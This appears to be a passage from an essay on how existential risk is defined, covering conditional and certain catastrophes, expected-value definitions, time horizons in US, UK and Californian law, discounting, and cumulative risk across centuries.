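The 0.05 is the chance that nobody tries, and the second term is the chance that somebody tries and fails. So the asteroid poses an ordinary existential risk of 14.5%. A warning that "this will kill us all" is often conditional in the same way. It can be a sincere prediction of what will happen if nobody acts, and the person giving it may hope to be wrong.

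Whether a catastrophe is certain is also a separate question from whether it is avoidable. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, a supernova or gamma-ray burst happens close enough to damage the Earth's ozone layer once every 250 to 500 million years. Nobody could stop one, but it is uncertain whether one will happen in the next million years. If people had a rocket that would deflect the asteroid, but everyone knew they would never agree to launch it, the strike would be avoidable but practically certain.

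Whether an outcome with a probability of one is a "risk" depends on which ordinary sense of the word is meant. If a risk is an unwanted event that may or may not occur, an event that is certain to happen is not one. If a risk is a probability, it can be 100%, and if it is expected harm, it is highest for a given harm when that harm is certain. Bostrom's 2002 standard, that "some subjective probability" of a bad outcome is enough, also seems to include certain outcomes, since one is a probability.

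In practice, whether a catastrophe can be avoided matters more than whether it fits the dictionary definition of "risk". Effective Altruism Concepts' *The likelihood of extinction* points out that if extinction were inevitable, people who want to do good would have more reason to work on problems where the benefits come soon. This holds if the extinction is near, but heat death gives people little reason to favor such problems, because nearly all of humanity's possible future comes before it.

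### Making avoidability part of the definition

Some definitions require that people could have prevented the catastrophe. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked researchers in AI safety and governance which kinds of AI catastrophe they found most likely. They defined an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that "could have been avoided had humanity's development, deployment or governance of AI been otherwise".

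The condition covers more than it seems. One reader pointed out that it includes a nuclear war in 2050 in which AI plays no part, if a well-designed AI would have prevented the war but nobody had built one. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases, but admitted they should have made this clear to the respondents. Another reader complained that the definition mixed up the danger of too much AI with the danger of too little, and also included the physical limits of what AI can do. The reply, in the discussion under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, was that physical limits are not included, because no human decision about AI can change the laws of physics.

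Like the word "premature", that last reply excludes from the definition whatever nobody could have changed. But the survey used avoidability mainly to decide which catastrophes were due to AI, and assumed these catastrophes were existential, so it is weaker evidence about how people use "existential risk" in general.

The tense of the survey's condition also matters. "Could have been avoided" refers to the decisions that led to the catastrophe. If a definition instead required that the catastrophe can *still* be avoided, the asteroid would stop being an existential risk once it was too late to launch a rocket, just when the danger became hopeless. The survey's wording doesn't have this problem, but it needs a limit on how far back to look, because somebody could have avoided nearly every disaster at some point.

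### Defining catastrophe by expected value

Another approach is to measure the loss directly, rather than set a deadline or ask what anyone could have done. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of ...", where "value" means whatever people ultimately care about.

"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" proposes a definition that allows for degrees of loss. If a tyranny takes over the world and there is only a slight chance of ever escaping it, it is unclear whether the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because the loss may or may not turn out to be permanent. Under the paper's definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe at once, because most of the expected value has been lost. If the remaining chance of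 escape later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe.

Greaves makes the idea precise in several ways. The simplest uses conditioning, which means working out what the probabilities become once the event is taken as given. Let V be value, let C be the possible catastrophe, and let X be the event that humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. C is an existential catastrophe if:

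E[V] − E[V|C] > α × (E[V] − E[V|X])

The left side is the expected value lost if C happens. The bracket on the right is the expected value that would be lost if humanity died out now, which is how Greaves measures the value of humanity's future. The cut-off α is the "large fraction" in the definition. She suggests that it might be 90% but says that 50% would also be reasonable. C is an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than that fraction of the expected value that immediate extinction would destroy.

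Measuring value relative to immediate extinction removes the need to agree on where zero lies, and it excludes good things that don't depend on humanity, such as pleasant lives on a distant planet. But it only works for people who think humanity's future is worth having. Suppose somebody expects the future to contain so much suffering that its expected value is −10, with immediate extinction at 0. With a 90% cut-off, the right side of the inequality is −9. An event that changes nothing removes 0, which is greater than −9, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves avoids this by assuming that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and she says that people who disagree will need a different benchmark.

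She would also add the word "permanent". Without it, the definition covers a case in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which life goes on as before. The loss could be as large as the loss from extinction, even though it would be over by 2200. She wants to exclude this case because it is unrealistic, and because the dangers that worry people would make the whole future worse.

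### The closer to certain, the smaller the loss

The expected-value definition handles heat death well. If the end of the universe is certain, every forecast of the future's value already accounts for it, so no expected value is lost when it happens. But the same reasoning partly applies to catastrophes that are very likely but not certain, because the more likely a catastrophe is, the less expected value is lost when it happens.

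Take the asteroid again. Let a good future, in which people deflect it, be worth 100. Let the bad future be worth 1, for the 500 years of life before the strike. Immediate extinction is worth 0. If p is the probability of the strike, the expected value beforehand is:

E[V] = 100 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 100 − 99p

If the strike happens, only the bad future is left, with a value of 1. The loss is therefore 99 − 99p, and the share of expected value that the strike removes is:

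(99 − 99p) / (100 − 99p)

| Probability of the strike | Expected value beforehand | Loss if it happens | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.1 | 89.1 | 98.9% |
| 0.9 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 90.8% |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.99 | 49.7% |
| 0.999 | 1.099 | 0.099 | 9.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The asteroid, the people and the explosion are the same in every row, but whether the strike counts as an existential catastrophe depends on its probability. With a cut-off of 50%, it counts at a probability of 0.9 but stops counting just below 0.99. With a cut-off of 90%, it stops counting at about 0.91.

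Similarly, when a company that everyone expects to fail goes bankrupt, its share price barely moves, because investors wrote off most of its value long before. If the probability of the strike is 0.99, the chance of a good future contributes 1 to the expected value (0.01 × 100), and the near-certain bad future contributes 0.99 (0.99 × 1). The strike eliminates the chance of a good future, which is only about half of the expected value that was left.

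The figures depend heavily on how much value the bad future has. If the 500 years before the strike were worth 0.01 instead of 1, a strike with a probability of 0.99 would still remove 99% of expected value, and the loss would stay above a 50% cut-off until the probability reached about 0.9999. Immediate extinction, worth 0, would remove all of the remaining expected value at any probability below one. So the problem mostly concerns catastrophes where the bad future still has some value, either because people survive or because good years come first, and these include most of the catastrophes people worry about.

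Greaves notes more generally that if a bad outcome already has a probability very close to one, its occurrence is not an existential catastrophe on this definition, because it is close to the status quo. She does not treat this as an objection, but it means that two people can agree about everything an asteroid would do and still disagree about whether it would be an existential catastrophe, merely because one is more pessimistic.

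One could reply that the catastrophe still happened, but earlier. When the probability of the asteroid strike rose from 0.1 to 0.99, expected value fell from 90.1 to 1.99, a drop of almost 98%, so whatever caused the rise could be the existential catastrophe. This reply works if an event caused the rise, such as a collision in space that knocked the asteroid towards the Earth, but it works badly if only people's knowledge changed.

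Suppose nobody can deflect the asteroid, astronomers give it a 10% chance of hitting, and an observatory is about to measure its path exactly. If the measurement shows a hit, expected value falls from 90.1 to 1. On the conditioning version of the definition, the measurement would be an existential catastrophe, although it harms no one. Greaves has the same worry about a case where people discover that a tyranny is permanent. She would prefer to call the discovery evidence of a catastrophe.

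Her solution is to replace conditioning with counterfactual imaging, which asks what would happen *if* the event occurred and lets it affect only what it can cause. A report from an observatory cannot move an asteroid. If the observatory had reported a hit, the asteroid would still have had a 10% chance of hitting, and in most cases the report would simply have been wrong. Expected value stays at 90.1, and the report is not a catastrophe. (Philosophers use the same tool in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which an action is evidence of a good outcome without bringing it about.)

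Imaging solves the problem in the observatory case but not in the asteroid case. The strike does cause the loss, but if it was already 99.9% likely, it still reduces expected value by only 9.0%.

### Catastrophes that have already happened

The last row of the table, where the probability is one, also applies to past events. If a permanent tyranny had taken over the world in 2010 and everybody had known about it since, the evidence in 2023 would already include the takeover. Taking it as given would then change no probabilities and remove no expected value, so the definition seems to imply, absurdly, that the takeover was not an existential catastrophe. Greaves calls this the "problem of old catastrophes".

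One reply is that whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the date from which it is judged. In 2023 the takeover *is* not an existential catastrophe, but it *was* one when it happened, because the relevant probabilities are those from before it happened. This works reasonably well, though it sounds like a grammatical trick, and it also helps with near-certain catastrophes. The asteroid strike removes 9.0% of expected value when judged from the eve of the impact, when its probability is 0.999, but 98.9% when judged from a time when its probability was 0.1. The drawback is that "the strike is an existential catastrophe" has no fixed truth value, so people who use the phrase have to say from what date they are judging.

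Greaves also suggests that the problem needn't be solved here, because it resembles a well-known problem about evidence. Scientists often count a fact as evidence for a theory even though they knew the fact before anyone proposed the theory. But on the standard account of evidence, a fact supports a theory by raising its probability, and a fact that is already known can't do that. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Greaves argues that it must have some answer, and that a similar answer should work for old catastrophes. She may well be right, but her argument doesn't supply that answer.

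Another approach is to use objective chances instead of evidence, which is what Cotton-Barratt and Ord had in mind from the start. The test is then whether expected value, calculated from the actual chances, dropped sharply between two dates. What anybody knew in 2023 doesn't affect how much the chances changed in 2010, so the old catastrophe still counts as a catastrophe. The observatory's report is no longer a problem either, because it doesn't change anyone's chances of survival.

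It is hard to say which chances these are. If the basic laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future has had a probability of one since the beginning of time, so expected value never changes and no existential catastrophe ever occurs. Greaves therefore turns to the chances used in larger-scale descriptions of the world, in which a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads whatever its atoms are doing. President Kennedy meant this kind of chance when he put the probability of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But chemistry, psychology and political science are all larger-scale descriptions, and it isn't obvious which of them should determine the chances. Mostly for that reason, she leans towards evidential probabilities, though she doesn't claim that the question is settled.

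Using objective chances also doesn't resolve the case of the near-certain asteroid. If its chance of striking really was 0.999 the day before, the strike itself removed very little, so most of the loss must have happened earlier.

The most direct solution is to drop expected value and define an existential catastrophe by the value actually lost. The asteroid strike replaces a future worth 100 with one worth 1, so it destroys 99% of the value in every row of the table, and this remains true in all later years. Heat death is still not a problem for the definition, because it happens in every possible future, so there is no future without it to use as a comparison.

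This version best matches what people would say about the asteroid, but it also has problems. Nobody could be sure at the time that an event was an existential catastrophe, since even the most secure tyranny might collapse the following year. It also counts trivial events as existential catastrophes if their consequences are bad enough. Greaves imagines helping somebody cross the road, which changes who is born later and leads, a century on, to a permanent tyranny. She finds calling the help an existential catastrophe "arguably a little strange" but mostly harmless, because nobody could have predicted the outcome and refusing to help was just as likely to end badly.

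Another difficulty is that the loss depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a second asteroid would have killed everyone a day later, the first one shortened humanity's future by only a day, so it would not count as an existential catastrophe even though it killed everyone. A defender could treat both asteroids as one event. That seems sensible here, but it means that measuring the actual loss still takes some judgement.

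### Does "potential" avoid the problem?

Greaves argues that these problems also apply to Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, which refer to humanity's potential rather than to expected value. In her view, the only good way to understand "potential" is as expected value.

She considers an alternative definition of humanity's potential, the value of the best future that is still possible. On this definition, no catastrophe would ever reduce humanity's potential, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in theory reassemble humanity atom by atom. Counting only realistic futures doesn't help much. If a tyranny has a 1% chance of collapsing, the best realistic future is as good as it was before the tyranny began, yet most people would say that something terrible had happened to humanity's prospects. Once small probabilities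 have to count for less than large ones, the natural measure is expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability.

"Potential" might also mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. Ord considers this reading in a note to *The Precipice*. Greaves rejects it because many existential catastrophes consist of humanity acting badly. For example, a permanent tyranny would end at once if everybody, including the tyrants, followed the best possible policy, so on this reading the tyranny would leave humanity's potential intact.

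Her objection is convincing for tyrannies, but the asteroid example supports the reading she rejects. Suppose people can still deflect the asteroid but almost certainly won't. If they acted as well as they could, the future would be worth 100, so humanity's potential stays at 100 until the last moment for a launch. When they let that moment pass, it falls to 1. This drop captures the whole loss, however predictable it was. A definition of this kind therefore gives the natural answer when a catastrophe is certain but avoidable, the case that expected value handles worst. It would be rash to treat the two terms as equivalent without specifying the kind of catastrophe.

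### Preventing a near-certain catastrophe

On the expected-value definition, a near-certain catastrophe removes little expected value when it happens, but preventing it adds an enormous amount. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a very large gain in expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", using the word J. R. R. Tolkien coined for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale. They suggest the origin of life as a probable example, since the expected value of the Earth's future may have become much greater once life existed. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope".

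Greaves counts an event as an existential eucatastrophe if the gain is comparable to, or greater than, the expected value of humanity's future before the event. When the asteroid has a 10% chance of striking, a successful deflection raises expected value from 90.1 to 100, a gain of about 11%, which is too small to be a eucatastrophe. When the chance is 99%, the same deflection raises expected value from 1.99 to 100, a gain of about 49 times the original amount. The deflection is then an existential eucatastrophe, even though the strike would not be an existential catastrophe under a 50% cut-off.

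At intermediate probabilities, such as 0.9, both labels apply. The strike would remove 90.8% of expected value, and deflection would multiply it by about nine. Anything that makes deflection more likely then both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope.

Greaves adds that people may hesitate to apply the labels so evenly, because some outcomes are not really events. Founding the first lasting settlement on another planet is an event, but humanity never founding one is not, because it doesn't happen on any particular day. So a person might call space settlement an existential eucatastrophe without calling the failure to achieve it a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord make the same point about a planet where life might have arisen but never did.

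Whether we call a certain catastrophe a risk doesn't affect how much we can gain by acting. If the future is worth 100 when an asteroid is deflected and 1 when it strikes, the difference is 99. Lowering the probability of a strike by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.99, whether it falls from 10% to 9% or from 99.9% to 98.9%. Similarly, someone who is almost sure that AI will end in disaster has as much reason to want a one-point reduction as someone who thinks disaster unlikely, provided the reduction takes the same resources to achieve.

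## Must the catastrophe come soon?

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions set no deadline. Bostrom's refers to "premature" extinction, but by the most generous benchmark, even extinction a billion years from now would be premature.

Published estimates nearly always cover a stated period. The conference participants in Oxford guessed the risk from pandemics before 2100, physicists gave limits on the risk per year of operating a particle accelerator, and Ord's figures are for the next hundred years. The period matters because a 1% chance of extinction would be alarming for next year but very reassuring for the next million years.

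### A period in the estimate or in the definition

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the total chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one from nuclear war at about one in 1,000. These estimates cover the period to about 2120. An asteroid due to hit the Earth in 500 years would not affect them, but it would still be an existential risk by Ord's definition.

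If the definition required the catastrophe to come within a hundred years, an asteroid due to strike in 500 years would not be an existential risk today. It would become one in 400 years, even though nothing about the asteroid would have changed.

Ord's estimates for the next hundred years can also include catastrophes that kill no one in that time. As Convergence Analysis points out, he dates slow disasters such as climate change by their point of no return, so a disaster whose harm arrives in 2300 can still count toward this century's total.

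People misread risk estimates when they forget which period the estimates cover. Some take "one in six" as the chance that humanity ever loses its potential, but it leaves out everything after 2120. Others take a tiny figure for this century as proof that a hazard isn't an existential risk, but it only shows that the hazard is unlikely to strike this century.

### Thirty years in American law

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of that year's defence authorisation law. The Act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", and this definition is now in the U.S. Code. It is narrower than Bostrom's or Ord's, since a permanent tyranny would not qualify. Like theirs, it sets no date and no minimum probability, as "potential" here just means possibility.

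The Act's time frame appears in its instructions for a report, in which Congress told the Secretary of Homeland Security to provide "expert estimates of cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk in the next 30 years" and to forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years. Congress also asked for a comprehensive list of threats, "including even those that may have very low likelihood". So neither probability nor timing determines what counts as an existential risk under the Act, although the estimate covers only the next 30 years.

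A new report is due every ten years, and each covers the next thirty. A report in 2024 would cover the years to 2054, and one in 2034 the years to 2064. A catastrophe in 2060 would fall within the period covered by three successive reports, those of 2034, 2044 and 2054.

The department gave the first assessment to a research centre that RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs for it. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) studied AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They read the Act broadly, looking at damage to societies and ecosystems as well as deaths, and at slow harms as well as sudden ones.

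But the table that summarises their findings has no thirty-year column. It gives each likelihood in a different form, and for AI it gives no number at all. Some of the figures are easy to convert if the yearly rate stays constant:

| Event | Likelihood in the assessment | Chance over thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid that could destroy a city | About once in 100 years | 26% |
| Asteroid that could devastate a country | About once in 100,000 years | 0.03% |
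| Asteroid that could devastate the world | About once in 10 million years | 0.0003% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 0.0067% a year | 0.2% |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century | Depends on when in the century the danger falls |
| AI catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | Unknown |

These are the chances that the event happens, not that it kills everyone. A small asteroid would leave almost all of humanity alive, and a supervolcanic eruption probably would too.

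Congress asked for separate estimates of each threat only "where reasonably feasible and credible", so Willis and colleagues could leave AI without a number. The request for a cumulative estimate has no such exception. In their summary, they say only that the total risk has been increasing and will probably keep increasing over the next decade. That is less than Congress wanted, but it is hard to see what else they could have done, since leaving AI out of the total would be misleading and including it would make the total depend heavily on a guess.

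### Two years or five in Britain

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, lists 95 risks and scenarios, from floods to cyber attacks, so that businesses and emergency planners can prepare for them. It illustrates the effect of limiting a list of risks to a short period, although existential risk isn't its subject.

The UK Government assesses the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years but of malicious acts over two, because malicious threats can change much more quickly, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The five-year period is fairly new. In its *UK risk register digest*, a summary of an earlier edition, the trade publication Professional Security welcomed the change from two years to five for non-malicious risks.

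Assessing a hazard over five years instead of two can make it look worse even though the hazard itself hasn't changed. If a hazard has a 0.4% chance of occurring each year, its chance is about 0.8% over two years and 2% over five. On the register's present scale, it would move from the 0.2–1% band to the 1–5% band.

Using two periods at once also distorts comparisons. A cyber attack with a 4% chance over two years falls in a lower band than a flood with a 6% chance over five years, even though the cyber attack is more likely in any given year.

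Officials also use probability to choose which version of a risk to put in the register. They use the "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". For a future pandemic, the UK Government assumes that up to half the population falls ill, and puts the chance at 5–25%. Officials would presumably exclude a pandemic that killed everyone as too unlikely. They can therefore include pandemics in the register, and rate them as catastrophic, while leaving out the version that matters most to people who study existential risk.

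So both timing and probability decide what the register covers. But a listed risk doesn't have to be likely, since the lowest band is for chances below 0.2%. In *Climate Change* (2025), a written answer to a parliamentary question, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis described the register's risks as events "likely to occur over the next two-five years". This is misleading, because the register puts the chance of even a pandemic at no more than one in four.

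Asked about climate tipping points, Jarvis replied that long-term trends are a separate matter that officials consider when they review the register. The government calls these trends chronic risks, meaning continuous challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. They include climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of AI. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them, using a different method from the register. Officials responsible for a sudden risk must show how chronic risks affect it, such as how AI makes cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

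This arrangement is better than ignoring everything beyond five years. But it sorts risks by both how soon and how suddenly they come, which don't always go together. A sudden AI disaster twelve years from now would come too late for the register, and it would fit awkwardly among challenges that do gradual damage.

Willis and colleagues found a similar difficulty in a paper submitted to the United Nations, which defines a global catastrophe as one that causes more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Cancer kills about 10 million people every year, and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million. They conclude that the definition must be meant for sudden, new events, although its thresholds don't limit it to them. Any definition that sets a threshold for deaths also needs to specify the period over which they are counted, or ordinary illness will eventually reach it.

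### "Foreseeable and material" in California

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, regulates the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. The law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" of certain harms. An analysis written for the California State Assembly before the bill became law describes the main harm as a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary written after the signing, also lists damage of over a billion dollars and notes that the harm must come from a single incident.

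The law therefore concerns catastrophic rather than existential harm. Fifty people are about one in every 160 million people alive. An AI system that killed everyone in one incident would easily exceed the limit, but a gradual and permanent loss of humanity's potential might involve no incident.

In legal usage, a risk is generally "foreseeable" if a reasonable person in the developer's position could have anticipated it, and "material" if it is significant enough to affect a sensible decision. ("Materially contribute" is a separate condition about how much the model contributed to the harm.) The phrase sets a probability threshold in words, excluding far-fetched possibilities without committing anyone to a figure such as one in a million.

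Leaving out the figure avoids false precision, but it makes some cases hard to decide. Suppose a new model has a one in a million chance of causing human extinction. If "material" refers to likelihood, a developer could argue that the risk is too small to count. If it refers to expected harm, the same risk means 8,000 expected deaths, which few people would call immaterial.

The definition has no time limit, so whether a risk counts depends on its probability. Timing matters only indirectly, because it is harder to foresee what a model will do in ten years than in ten days. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This reporting schedule does not set how far ahead developers must look.

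### The case for a horizon

Governments can't prepare for every danger at once, so they need to rank them, and a common time horizon lets them do that. Suppose one hazard has a 2% chance of killing everyone in the next five years and none after that. Another has no chance of doing so for twenty years, but a 20% chance by the end of the century. The first hazard ranks higher on a five-year list but lower on a hundred-year list. An official who has to act right away will probably want the five-year list.

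Another concern is fairness to people alive now. Willis and colleagues cite an estimate that perhaps 80 trillion people are still to come, or about 10,000 for each person alive today. If officials added up everyone's interests, those of the present generation would count for very little. The political scientist Joseph Nye called this a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Similarly, some critics complain that talk of extinction from AI takes money and attention away from the harm AI systems already do.

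These are reasons to limit how much a government spends on distant dangers, not to deny that the dangers exist. A hospital can treat heart attacks before slow-growing cancers and still regard the cancers as diseases. The second hazard in the example still carries a 20% chance of extinction, whichever list the official uses.

Another argument for a time horizon is that forecasts get less reliable the further ahead they go. Climate scientists can predict near-term temperatures fairly well but are less certain about later decades. Past records can also mislead. Professional Security observes that in some places, floods that used to happen once in a hundred years now happen once in three.

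But the assessment for Congress shows that distance in time is only one source of uncertainty, and often not the main one. Geologists and astronomers can estimate fairly well how often very large asteroids hit the Earth, even though the average gap is about 10 million years. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI over the next ten years. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* points out that there has never been a global catastrophe in its sense, so forecasters can't rely on past frequencies and have to use near misses, statistical models and current trends. That problem is as serious for next year as for next century. If the aim is to exclude unreliable forecasts, a rule about the quality of the evidence would work better than one about dates.

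Treating an uncertain probability as a small one is also a mistake. If people have no idea whether a technology will be dangerous in 2150, they have no grounds for putting the danger at zero, as a cut-off at 2100 in effect does. They may not yet know what to do about it, though, which is a reasonable ground for waiting.

The argument from later generations has the same structure. People in 2400 will probably understand asteroids better and have better rockets than people do now. If deflecting the asteroid is expensive and unreliable today but will be cheap and easy in 300 years, it makes sense to leave the job to them. But the argument presupposes that the asteroid is already a danger, since otherwise no one would need to deflect it.

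It also works only if people in 2400 exist and can still launch rockets. An extinction next century would rule that out. This may be the best reason to work on near dangers first, and even someone who cares only about the distant future can accept it.

### What happens at the cut-off

A fixed date makes the definition depend on small differences in timing. If only catastrophes before 2100 count, extinction in December 2099 is an existential catastrophe but extinction in January 2100 isn't. A policy that delayed extinction by that one month could be said to have eliminated the risk, even though humanity would survive only a month longer.

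An estimate of the risk before a fixed date also covers a shorter period as that date approaches. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is a constant 0.1% a year. The chance of one before 2100 is then about 7% when estimated at the start of 2026, but only 1% at the start of 2090. A reader comparing the two estimates might think the world had become much safer.

A moving horizon, such as "the next hundred years", stays the same length, but dangers can still start to count as existential risks simply because time has passed. That is harmless in an estimate, where readers can see which period it covers and ask for a longer one. It would be worse in a definition, because anyone who asked about later dangers would be told that "existential risk" was the wrong term for those dangers.

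A horizon can also be shorter than the time a remedy takes. Suppose it takes forty years to find an asteroid, build a spacecraft and push the asteroid off course. An agency that considers only the next thirty years will first notice the threat thirty years before impact, which is ten years too late. In general, if a remedy takes L years and the horizon is H years, the agency will notice the danger L − H years too late whenever L is greater than H.

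Strictly, this is an argument about when to act, and a longer horizon would satisfy it. It suggests setting a separate horizon for each hazard, at least as long as the slowest worthwhile remedy takes. Five years may be long enough for flood defences that take two years to build, but far too short for changing the world's energy supply. But people have to recognise a hazard before they can choose the right horizon for it, so the definition has to come first.

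### Do later deaths matter less?

Some people would give distant catastrophes less weight however good the forecasts were. Economists call this discounting. At a yearly discount rate r, a harm that comes in t years has a weight of:

1 / (1 + r)^t

There are three reasons to discount future harms. The first is that future people may be richer, so losing a given sum of money will hurt them less. This justifies discounting money, but being rich doesn't make it less bad to be killed. The second is that humanity may not survive long enough for the harm to occur. This is also a good reason, but anyone who has already included it in the probability of the harm shouldn't count it again. The third is pure time preference, the view that a harm matters less simply because it is later.

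Pure time preference has extreme results when applied to deaths over long periods. The table applies it to the asteroid that kills eight billion people in 500 years.

| Yearly discount rate | Number of deaths today with the same weight |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8 billion |
| 0.1% | 4.9 billion |
| 1% | 55 million |
| 3% | 3,000 |

If we discount future deaths at 3% a year, letting an asteroid kill everyone in 500 years is better than letting 4,000 people die today. I doubt that many people who use that rate would accept this trade once they saw it. If a company buries poison that will leak in 2500, that is about as bad as burying poison that will leak next year and kill the same number of people.

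A more moderate view is that people have special duties to their families, fellow citizens and other members of their communities. Willis and colleagues describe ethical theories of this kind and the objection that they are too parochial. Such duties might justify a government in putting living people first. But they don't imply that deaths lose 3% of their importance every year, or that deaths stop mattering after any particular year.

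Discounting doesn't directly provide a deadline either, because the weight given to a future catastrophe keeps falling without reaching zero. On an outcome-only definition, discounting also makes no difference to what counts as an existential risk, because the asteroid would cause human extinction whatever weight anyone gave to it.

The expected-value definition is different because it lets people decide what they value. If someone values later years less, extinction in 500 years removes very little expected value.

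Suppose that humanity would last indefinitely barring catastrophe, and that every year of its future is equally good before discounting. At an annual discount rate of r, the share of discounted value that lies more than t years ahead is then 1/(1 + r)^t. At a rate of 3%, half of the discounted value falls within about the next 23 years, so with Greaves's cut-off at 50%, extinction would be an existential catastrophe only if it came within that time. With the cut-off at 90%, it would have to come within about four years. At a rate of 1%, the limits would be about 70 years and 11 years.

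So discounting can add a deadline to a definition that doesn't mention one. The deadline also depends on when someone applies the definition. At a 3% discount rate, extinction in 2500 would not count as an existential catastrophe if judged today, but it would if judged in 2490. A supporter of the expected-value definition can avoid this by requiring the measure of value to treat all years alike, but that is a moral claim, and people who discount will reject it.

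## Does a small risk in every century make catastrophe certain?

Ord's estimate of one in six covers only the next hundred years. The University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* compares those odds to playing the game with one bullet in a six-shot revolver. A player will probably survive one round, but probably not a round every day for a fortnight.

### From one century to many

Let r be the risk per century, the probability of an existential catastrophe in a given century if none has happened before. The chance of getting through one century is 1 − r. If r stays the same, the chance of getting through two is (1 − r) × (1 − r), and the chance of getting through n is (1 − r)^n. The cumulative risk, or the probability of a catastrophe at some point in those n centuries, is therefore:

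1 − (1 − r)^n

At one in six, humanity has a (5/6)^10 or 16% chance of surviving ten centuries, so the cumulative risk is about 84%. At 1% per century, the cumulative risk over a hundred centuries is about 63%. (Adding up the risks would give 167% and 100%. That is too high because a later century is only dangerous if humanity reaches it.)

| Risk per century | Over 10 centuries | Over 100 centuries | Over 1,000 centuries |
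|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 84% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

However small r is, the cumulative risk approaches 100% over enough centuries. So "unlikely soon" and "nearly certain eventually" can describe the same risk. If one person says that a 1% risk is no reason to panic and another says that catastrophe is almost certain, they may agree on the facts but be thinking of different periods.

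The formula can also be used to estimate past risk from how long humanity has survived. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord says that *Homo sapiens* has been around for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had posed a 1% risk in each of them, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. Ord concludes that the natural risk is probably below one in 2,000 per century. The same reasoning can't be used for nuclear weapons or AI, which are too new to have such a record.

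### An average is not a constant

The figure of 84% assumes that the risk is one in six in every century, which Ord doesn't claim. Risks can change within a few years. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) reports that the danger from climate change has been falling and that the danger from nuclear war has risen since Russia invaded Ukraine.

Putting an average into the formula also makes the cumulative risk too high. The largest part of Ord's one in six is a one in ten risk from AI, which he describes as an average over a broad range of possible values. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk is one in three in every century, and a 50% chance that there is no risk at all. The average is one in six, but the probability of a catastrophe within ten centuries is only 49%, because in half of the cases humanity is safe for good.

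In this example, each century humanity survives is evidence that the world is one of the safe ones. After one century, the estimated risk for the next falls from 16.7% to 13.3%, although the world has not changed. So the formula is reliable when people know r fairly well, as they do for asteroids, and less reliable when r combines very different guesses.

### When the risk falls

If the risk falls fast enough, humanity can keep a good chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and halves every century after that. The chance of surviving all of them is:

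5/6 × 11/12 × 23/24 × 47/48 × ... ≈ 0.70

The chance of having survived is 83% after one century, 76% after two and 73% after three, and it never drops below 70%. More than half of the total 30% chance of catastrophe falls in the first century.

It isn't enough for the risk to fall. If it went from one in six to one in seven, then one in eight, and so on, it would fall in every century for ever. But the chance of surviving n centuries would be:

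5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 × ... = 5/(n + 5)

The chance of survival in this example is one in three after ten centuries and one in 200 after 995, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. Whether catastrophe is certain depends on the sum of the risks in all the centuries to come. Here the sum grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain in the end, whereas in the halving example the sum never exceeds one third.

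Ord calls a future in which the total risk stays small "existential security". *What is existential security*, a summary of this part of his book, quotes his definition of it as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". In Ord's example, the risk starts at 1% per century and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, which leaves a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If the risk stayed at 1%, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, which Ord points out is only 5% of the time it has survived so far.

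He compares the total to a budget that all generations share and none can refill. This generation seems to be using it up very quickly. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) calculates that if the target were a risk of one in a million per century and the present generation ran a risk of one in ten, that generation would use up the allowance of a hundred thousand generations.

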